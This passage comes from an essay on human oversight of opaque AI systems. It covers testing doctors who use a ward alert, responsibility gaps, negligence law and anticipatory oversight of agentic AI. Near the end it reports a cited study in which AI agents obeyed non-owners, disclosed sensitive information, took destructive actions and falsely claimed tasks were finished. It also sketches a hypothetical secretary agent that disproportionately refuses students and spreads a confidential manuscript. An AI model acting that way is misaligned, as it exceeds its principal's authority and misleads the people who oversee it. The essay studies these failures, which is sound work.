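With this measure, a hospital can write a requirement about results. Most of the work is in choosing the cases and the pass mark. One version might read:

- Before the alert goes live, the doctors who will use it must judge at least 500 past alerts from their own ward between them, with the display, time limits and shifts they will normally have.
- For each patient, the doctor first decides without the alert. She then sees it, estimates how many of 100 such patients would deteriorate if she treated them and if she waited, and decides again.
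- The final decisions must score higher than both following every alert and deciding without the alert, and must gain at least half of what the best available rule would add.
- The average estimate for each option must be within 10 percentage points of the hospital's best evidence.
- The doctors must also catch at least eight of ten planted faults, such as an impossible temperature.
- The hospital must repeat the test every year, and whenever the software, the treatment or the mix of patients changes.

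The doctor who gained a third would fail. But 100 alerts are too few to pass or fail anyone with confidence. A gain of 10 points has a margin of error of about 14 points for the doctor who treats 80 patients and about 22 for the one who treats 60. If the gain stayed at 10 points, it would exceed its margin of error after about 200 alerts for the first doctor and 500 for the second. The other figures are only examples, and a hospital should demand more where mistakes do more harm.

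The past alerts should come from a silent run, in which staff don't see the alerts. Even then, staff will have treated some patients who worried them, and a patient who recovered because of that treatment would be wrongly counted as healthy. A hospital with no evidence about the effect of treatment couldn't score its own test, and it would be better off learning this before the launch.

Asking doctors to decide unaided first makes it possible to calculate the score. But, as the rearrest experiment suggests, it may also make them look better than they would on the ward, where the alert usually arrives before they have formed a view. A second group should therefore see the alert immediately, as a check.

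The hospital can test the display before it recruits any doctors. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes calculating how much an explanation could add for an ideal user, and then how much it could add to the decisions people already make. In the case it presents, the explanations could add little to those decisions. If the doctor saw only the words "high risk" and had no chart, all 100 alerts would look the same to her. The best possible score would then be 50, too low for even a skilled doctor to pass. Marking the alerts that rest on a single reading would raise the limit to 80. The hospital can therefore raise the limit by changing the display, but whether the doctor reaches it depends on her.

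### Can a test capture judgement?

Wood and Rebera would doubt that any such list can guarantee good decisions. They think the most valuable thing a person brings to an opaque system is practical judgement, which nobody can reduce to rules. They draw on Aristotle, who thought a person of good character and long experience sees what a situation calls for and does it. All practical rules have exceptions, and recognising an exception takes more than applying another rule.

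One of Wood and Rebera's examples is the "naked soldier". Software may correctly identify an enemy combatant whom troops are allowed to attack, but an officer might hold her fire because the man is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. No designer could list every such circumstance in advance. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns from small signs what the animal is about to do. They accept that good rules and displays help, but argue that only people who already have judgement can use them well.

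This is a strong objection to a requirement that specifies only a display or a procedure, since the two doctors in the table could have had the same screen and training. It is weaker against a requirement that scores decisions, because decisions can be scored without specifying how a good doctor reaches them. A driving examiner can tell whether a learner judges gaps in traffic safely, even if neither could write down the rule. A doctor who waits because a patient "just looks fine" gets full credit if such patients usually turn out to be well. If her judgement draws on signs that the hospital never recorded, she could score above 80, and the hospital would learn that its best rule was missing something.

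Wood and Rebera also argue that if human judgement could be codified, developers could and probably would have built it into the software. That doesn't follow, because machine learning often produces skills that nobody can state as rules, such as recognising birds in photographs. The difficulty of writing a skill down is therefore weak evidence that only people can have it.

Their proposal would benefit from testing. They treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload can use up, and say a commander should avoid opaque systems by default, delegating to one only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making all the decisions that matter. They imagine a meter of judgement that runs from 100 to 0, and say that someone who has delegated should end the day close to 0, since otherwise she delegated more than she had to. This would keep her skills in use, but it would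 leave a doctor on a night shift with little judgement in reserve for an emergency at 6 a.m.

This measure relies on the commander assessing herself, and people may not be good at that. Among the triage nurses, Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri found no significant link between confidence and any of the three levels of awareness, although a study of 40 people could easily miss one. A hospital could give doctors part of the test at the start of a night shift and part at the end. If their scores fell sharply after eight hours, the drop would be a better reason to change the shifts than the doctors' own sense of how tired they were.

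### What a passing score leaves open

The test's most obvious gap is rare events. If one alert in 1,000 involves a dangerous drug interaction, a test with 500 alerts has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no such case. The hospital can plant dangerous cases in the test, but only of kinds that someone has thought of. Experienced judgement may be the best protection against dangers that nobody has imagined, and the test gives little information about who has it.

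The score also counts only the consequences included in B and H. Treating a flagged patient may take a nurse away from the next bed or frighten a family, and a doctor would get no credit for avoiding these effects. The catalogue by Mansi and colleagues could help a hospital extend the list. The naked soldier is a harder case. The merciful officer would lose points on a test that rewarded correct attacks on enemy combatants. Here Wood and Rebera's objection does succeed, because the disagreement is over which results are good, and she may be using judgement to recognise that the scoring is wrong. Reviewers should therefore read the reasons in a sample of cases where good doctors lost points, and change the scoring if the reasons are sound.

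Later cases may not resemble the test. Biewer and colleagues discuss the diesel scandal, in which millions of cars passed a single, precisely defined emissions test with software that turned the cleaning system off under other conditions. Doctors' test results can also mislead, to a lesser degree, without any cheating. Doctors may concentrate harder when they know they are being scored, or learn a rule that works only for last winter's patients. Biewer and colleagues recommend checking cars on driving profiles that are close to the standard test but don't match it. A hospital could similarly alter past cases slightly, use records from another season and insert test cases into ordinary shifts, as long as nobody treats a real patient on the basis of a test case.

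Wood and Rebera suggest that people who only partly understand a system should restrict where and when they use it. Likewise, if the alert passes its test, a hospital could switch it on only for the wards, shifts and kinds of patient that the test covered.

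## Who answers for consequences the user could not foresee?

A hospital can test its alert and its doctors, limit the alert to the wards the test covered, and still have a patient die in a way nobody expected. Suppose a faulty blood result triggers the alert, and the doctor starts intravenous fluids at once. The patient is not deteriorating, but she has a weak heart. The fluid fills her lungs and she dies. Her family wants to know who is responsible.

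Philosophers usually say that a person is morally responsible for a harm only if she meets two conditions. The causal condition requires that her action caused or contributed to the harm. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, enough to see that harm could follow. The doctor clearly meets the causal condition. The system's opacity makes it doubtful that she meets the epistemic condition, because she couldn't see which inputs had raised the score and so couldn't tell that one of them was wrong.

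But she may not have needed to see them. On the first imaginary ward, about seven in ten alerts are false, and doctors know that fluids can harm a patient with a weak heart. If the hospital had told her the error rate, she could have weighed that risk without knowing what triggered this alert. She has a better excuse if it hadn't told her, but a poor one if she skipped a chart that recorded the heart condition, because ignorance excuses people only when nobody could reasonably expect them to avoid it.

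### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A learning system learns its behaviour from data, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict what it will do, and holding them responsible would be unfair. The machine can't be responsible either, because it isn't a moral agent. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

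The argument that nobody could foresee the consequences is weaker than it looks for ordinary errors. Anyone with the error rates could predict about 95 false alerts for every 1,000 patients, even though nobody could predict that a particular patient would trigger one on a particular night. A hospital that accepts this number knows that its doctors will sometimes treat patients who don't need treatment.

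One reply to Matthias traces responsibility back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be too drunk to notice a cyclist, but he is still responsible for hitting her because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a hospital is responsible for the results if it switches on the alert in the second imaginary ward, where treating every flagged patient does more harm than good. Before delegating anything, it could have counted how many of its patients deteriorate.

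Tracing responsibility back works only if somebody made a mistake earlier. In the Yale trial of kidney alerts, patients with alerts died more often in two of the six hospitals. If the alerts caused the extra deaths, it is hard to name anyone who should have known beforehand. Most earlier studies had favoured such alerts, and a randomised trial is about the best precaution available.

### Blaming the person nearest the system

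An inquiry into the patient's death would probably start with the doctor, because her name is on the order for fluids. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if she had little control over what happened. The doctor didn't choose the alert, its threshold or the wording of the message on her phone. She may also have lacked things she needed to oversee the system effectively, such as enough information or sleep.

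Companies have an interest in blaming the user. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla argued that the driver using its Autopilot system should have paid attention and stepped in. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* says that the jury found this unconvincing. That is only partly right, because the jury held Tesla liable but assigned most of the fault to the driver. The verdict wasn't necessarily unfair to him, since a driver who can look up and brake has real control. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits cases in which a person gets more blame than their control justifies.

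People can also blame themselves for what they couldn't control. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone on ten 40-second flights. In each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the person had up to seven seconds to choose from six listed actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, the software left all six available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The right action was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash.

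People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. But people with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's summary reports no change in the software's responsibility, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

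When the software left people only one action, they chose correctly more often, as expected, since the software was always right. Leaving two or four actions brought no significant improvement over leaving six. So the software made the flights safer only when it removed the choice that made people feel responsible.

People with two or more options felt more responsible for the tenth crash than people with one, although nobody could have prevented it. Some of the first group had also made mistakes on earlier flights, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a designer could make users feel responsible by adding an option that doesn't really help them. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". In their experiment, people rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. A "dismiss"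 button on the ward alert would also be a pseudo-choice if the doctor had no time to find out whether she should press it.

The participants were not trained drone operators, and no real drone was at risk. Doctors may feel responsible for their patients regardless of what the system lets them do. Whether or not they do, an inquiry shouldn't treat a doctor's guilt as evidence that she could have prevented a patient's death.

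### What negligence law expects people to foresee

The patient's family could sue for negligence. In the United States, they would have to show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused an injury, and that the breach and the injury were closely enough connected for the law to hold the defendant liable. Lawyers call this last requirement proximate cause. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts consider foreseeability at three stages.

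| Stage | Who usually decides | What the defendant must have been able to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The judge | It varies by state, from nothing to the particular injury |
| Breach | The jury | That the conduct could injure someone, how likely that was and how severe the injury could be |
| Proximate cause | The jury | An injury of the same general kind |

The exact injury doesn't matter at the breach stage. Abungu takes an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they created the same risks.

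Juries also consider what precautions the defendant could have taken. In a well-known 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm.

Suppose, as before, that one in ten alerts on the first ward comes from a data error. If doctors treat all of these patients, the net loss is about 10 units of benefit for every 135 alerts. A filter for impossible values would prevent some of this loss and might take a programmer a few hours. The Toronto developers wrote one. A developer who left out such a filter would struggle to defend that decision, even if nobody could have predicted which patient the error would harm.

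At the proximate-cause stage, the injury must be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", in the words of one court. The parties often disagree about how precisely to describe what happened. The family's lawyer would say that unnecessary treatment harmed a patient, which anyone could foresee. The developer's lawyer would say that a rare laboratory fault interacted with dozens of other inputs to produce a score that no engineer could have predicted.

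Abungu writes that a claim may fail if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, but in the case he cites for this, the court held that the injury was foreseeable. A collision had sent a railway engine round a circular track and into a second crash, which injured a passenger. In another case he cites, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that this death was foreseeable too. Courts that follow these decisions would give an opaque system's developer little protection, because opacity mainly hides how the harm comes about, and unnecessary fluids, for example, are equally dangerous whatever triggered the alert.

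A claim can still fail at the duty stage if the harm was unforeseeable. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which fell, exploded and injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. States now differ widely. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty, while courts in New York and some other states examine the details of each case.

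Abungu imagines an AI agent that schedules operations in a hospital and wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. If a state requires detailed proof at the duty stage, the developer can argue that this particular scheduling error was unforeseeable, and the judge may dismiss the case before a jury hears it. Abungu proposes that judges instead recognise a duty whenever an autonomous agent physically injures someone through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The jury would then decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether the injury was foreseeable enough for liability.

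The proposal covers only highly autonomous agents, so it would not apply to the ward alert. It would still leave the heart patient's family with much to prove, and would mainly give them a chance to obtain and present the evidence.

### Can developers use opacity as a defence?

Abungu favours injured people mainly because developers chose the opacity. Engineers always decide which parts of a problem to leave out, and developers who choose a large neural network leave it to find its own rules. This usually makes the system more accurate, but the developers give up some ability to explain its results. Abungu thinks it unfair for them to benefit from this choice and then escape liability because the system surprised them.

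Courts sometimes reason this way in other fields. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a 1970 California case in which a father and son drowned in a hotel pool. The law required either a lifeguard or a warning sign, and the hotel had neither. Nobody saw what happened. The court required the hotel to prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A hospital or developer that failed to keep records of an alert's inputs would be in a similar position.

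The argument from choice is most convincing when a clearer system would have worked about as well, as in Toronto. It is weaker if the clearer system would miss more ill patients, because choosing the opaque alert could then be the more careful decision. For some tasks, such as writing fluent text, no readable system performs comparably, so the developer's choice is whether to sell the opaque one. Readable systems can also surprise their users, as the kidney alerts did even though any doctor could have read the rule behind them.

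The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that liability for unforeseeable harm won't make anyone more careful, because people can't take precautions against what they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that developers might respond with general precautions, such as more transparent models. A developer can also test a system on unusual patients, limit its use or keep better logs without knowing which error will occur.

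Rane also places most of the responsibility on developers, but for a different reason. People predict each other's behaviour fairly well because they have similar bodies, experiences and customs. The instincts they use to do this mislead them about AI, especially when it writes like a sensible person. Rane concludes that ordinary users should not be responsible for foreseeing how AI will behave. Developers have the time, money and access to study it, so they should have a duty to test their systems thoroughly and publish what they find. They now have little incentive to do so, because a developer who looks for dangers may find evidence that others can use against it.

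This is a good argument about someone using a chatbot at home. A hospital is a different kind of user, since it knows things that the developer can't find out. It would be fairer to ask, for each harm, who could have discovered the danger at reasonable cost:

| What went wrong | Who could have found out | How |
|---|---|---|
| The alert accepts impossible readings | The developer | By testing it with faulty data |
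| The hospital uses the alert where few patients are ill | The hospital | By counting deteriorations on that ward |
| The doctor gives fluids despite a recorded heart condition | The doctor | By reading the chart |
| Patients with correct alerts die more often | Perhaps nobody before a trial | By comparing patients with and without alerts |

Several people may have missed the same danger. If a patient dies after the developer left a filter out of the system and the doctor didn't read the chart, either of them could have prevented the death, and the fault of one doesn't excuse the other.

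### When harmless actions add up to harm

The ward alert produces one message at a time, so an inquiry can at least identify the decision that went wrong. An AI agent is harder to judge because it pursues a goal through many actions, with little or no approval of each one, and the harm may come from all of them together.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group who uses an agent as her secretary. It sorts messages, writes routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. There is a good reason for each refused meeting, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students, whom she has a duty to supervise. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript several times. Each recipient has a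 plausible reason to see it, but together the messages spread confidential work much further than she would allow.

Suppose an agent receives 200 meeting requests in a week and declines 40, including 16 of the 20 from students. It has turned away 80 per cent of students and only 13 per cent of everyone else. The user wouldn't notice this from single refusals or from the overall refusal rate of 20 per cent, which looks reasonable.

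Approving every action herself, at 40 items an hour and one minute each, would take her 40 minutes of every hour, and she would hardly need the agent. If she reviews only the overall results, she may not learn of the problem until after the students have missed their supervision. Baum and colleagues therefore propose that she do much of the oversight before the agent starts.

She begins by writing what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. The entries in the table are invented.

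| Part of the agenda | What she might write |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine messages within a day and keep mornings free for research |
| Limits on authority | Never send unpublished work to anyone outside the group |
| Values and commitments | Supervising students matters more than speaking to journalists |
| Escalation conditions | Ask me before declining a student twice, or if a message mentions confidentiality |

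Much of this comes from her existing roles. Her university has rules on confidentiality, and as a supervisor she has duties to students. The agenda can't be just a list of fixed rules, because most of its reasons have exceptions. For example, she may normally decline journalists she doesn't know but want to hear from one who is also an old collaborator.

The agent then works within the agenda. Its training should make it responsive to her reasons, while technical limits prevent some actions regardless of what it would otherwise do. When it meets an escalation condition, it stops and asks her. She therefore still approves some individual actions, but only where she has decided in advance to do so.

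Afterwards she inspects what the agent did, looking for patterns across many actions. From the refusals, she might realize that she had always assumed students came first but had never written it down. Inspection can also reveal conflicts between her instructions, and it gives students and colleagues a chance to object. She then revises the agenda, and the cycle begins again. For example, she might tell the agent to stop and ask whenever it has declined more than a quarter of students' requests in a week.

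Inspection comes too late for the first 16 refusals. That may be acceptable for meetings, which she can rearrange, but she can't recall a leaked manuscript. The more permanent the possible harm, the more she has to rely on limits she sets beforehand.

Baum and colleagues describe four ways the process can fail. Each has a different cause, which helps show who should answer for it.

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
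|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never wrote that students should have priority | The research-group head |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the system turned it into a rigid rule that ignores her exceptions | The provider of the agent |
| Compliance | The system held the right instruction, but the agent forwarded the manuscript anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The logs showed the refusals, but she didn't read them | The research-group head, or the provider if the logs were unreadable |

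The classification is useful, but real cases may be hard to place. If the agent ignores a vague instruction, the provider will say the user specified it badly, and the user will say the agent didn't comply. Accurate logs of which instructions the agent received and how it applied them would help settle this.

Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a live test in which AI agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on computer systems. Some agents also reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't.

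Baum and colleagues conclude from such evidence that current agents probably don't meet the requirements of their proposal. If so, they think organisations should postpone high-risk uses rather than lower the requirements. They acknowledge that someone could write agendas and keep inspection records just to look responsible. Their paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether agendas reduce harm. A simple test would be to give the same agent to two sets of research groups, one with agendas and weekly inspections and one with ordinary instructions, and compare how many students were refused and how many documents were leaked in each set.

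The same problem could arise if a hospital replaced the ward alert with an agent that ordered tests, changed how often nurses checked patients and moved staff between beds. Each change in favour of a flagged patient might be sensible, but every nurse the agent moves leaves less attention for the first ward's 865 patients without an alert, 10 of whom are ill. The hospital could set a maximum time between checks for every patient and require the agent to ask before exceeding it. However, Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility covers only one person in charge of one or more agents. They leave institutions such as hospitals, where many people share decisions, to later work.

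### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the research-group head writes a good agenda, inspects the results carefully and revises the agenda when necessary, but the agent still exposes a confidential draft through an interaction nobody had seen before. She did nothing wrong, so Matthias would find a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues argue that she must still answer to the colleague whose draft it was.

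They separate answerability from blame. A person is answerable when someone can justifiably demand an explanation from them. She might justify what happened by showing that her instructions were right, or admit that they were faulty and offer an excuse, such as a danger she couldn't reasonably have known about. She deserves blame only if she can do neither. Even if she isn't to blame, she still owed her colleague the explanation, and an apology may be appropriate too.

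The position has some intuitive support. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would not blame him, but they would think it strange if he felt no more involved than a passer-by and refused to speak to the parents.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to answerability without fault. On his view, a person is answerable for something only if she had access to the reasons against doing it, which requires a chance to respond to them in the situation. If nobody could have foreseen the leak, she had no such chance. She also has no bad policy to correct afterwards, so she has nothing to answer for.

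Baum and colleagues reply with an argument that Kiener, a co-author, had made earlier. Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity, but distinguishes the chance to notice a danger at the moment of action from the chance to take precautions against that type of harm beforehand. She lacked the first but had the second when she wrote and revised the agenda, and the precautions she took were already a response to the reasons against exposing confidential work.

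The reply distinguishes a type of harm from the exact path to it, much as negligence law does. It works well for leaks, because anyone who gives an agent access to manuscripts knows it might leak them. It works less well for a type of harm nobody has imagined, since nobody can take precautions specifically against that. Baum and colleagues restrict answerability to harms that a person's role requires her to guard against, so they don't claim that someone must answer for everything. Shoemaker could also object that they have changed the subject, because a duty to explain is much weaker than the responsibility Matthias thought was missing. Baum and colleagues accept part of this, since they treat compensation as a separate question.

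A duty to explain is still worth having when a system is opaque. Even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent sent the draft, the colleague has a right to an answer, and the research-group head can explain what she allowed the agent to do, what she told it to protect and how she checked its work. If the agent also failed to follow the agenda, its provider is answerable too. Baum and colleagues hold that each of them then owes a full answer. In practice, each may refer the colleague to the other, so organisations should agree in advance on who answers first.

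On the ward, the hospital is the obvious one to answer to the family, because it chose the alert and they already deal with it. It could tell them that a faulty blood result triggered the alert, how often such alerts are wrong and why it considered that rate acceptable. It could also say whether the doctor saw the heart condition in the chart and what the hospital would change. The developer would owe the hospital an explanation of why the software accepted the faulty result. If neither the hospital, the developer nor the doctor was negligent, the family would get these answers but probably no compensation under negligence law.
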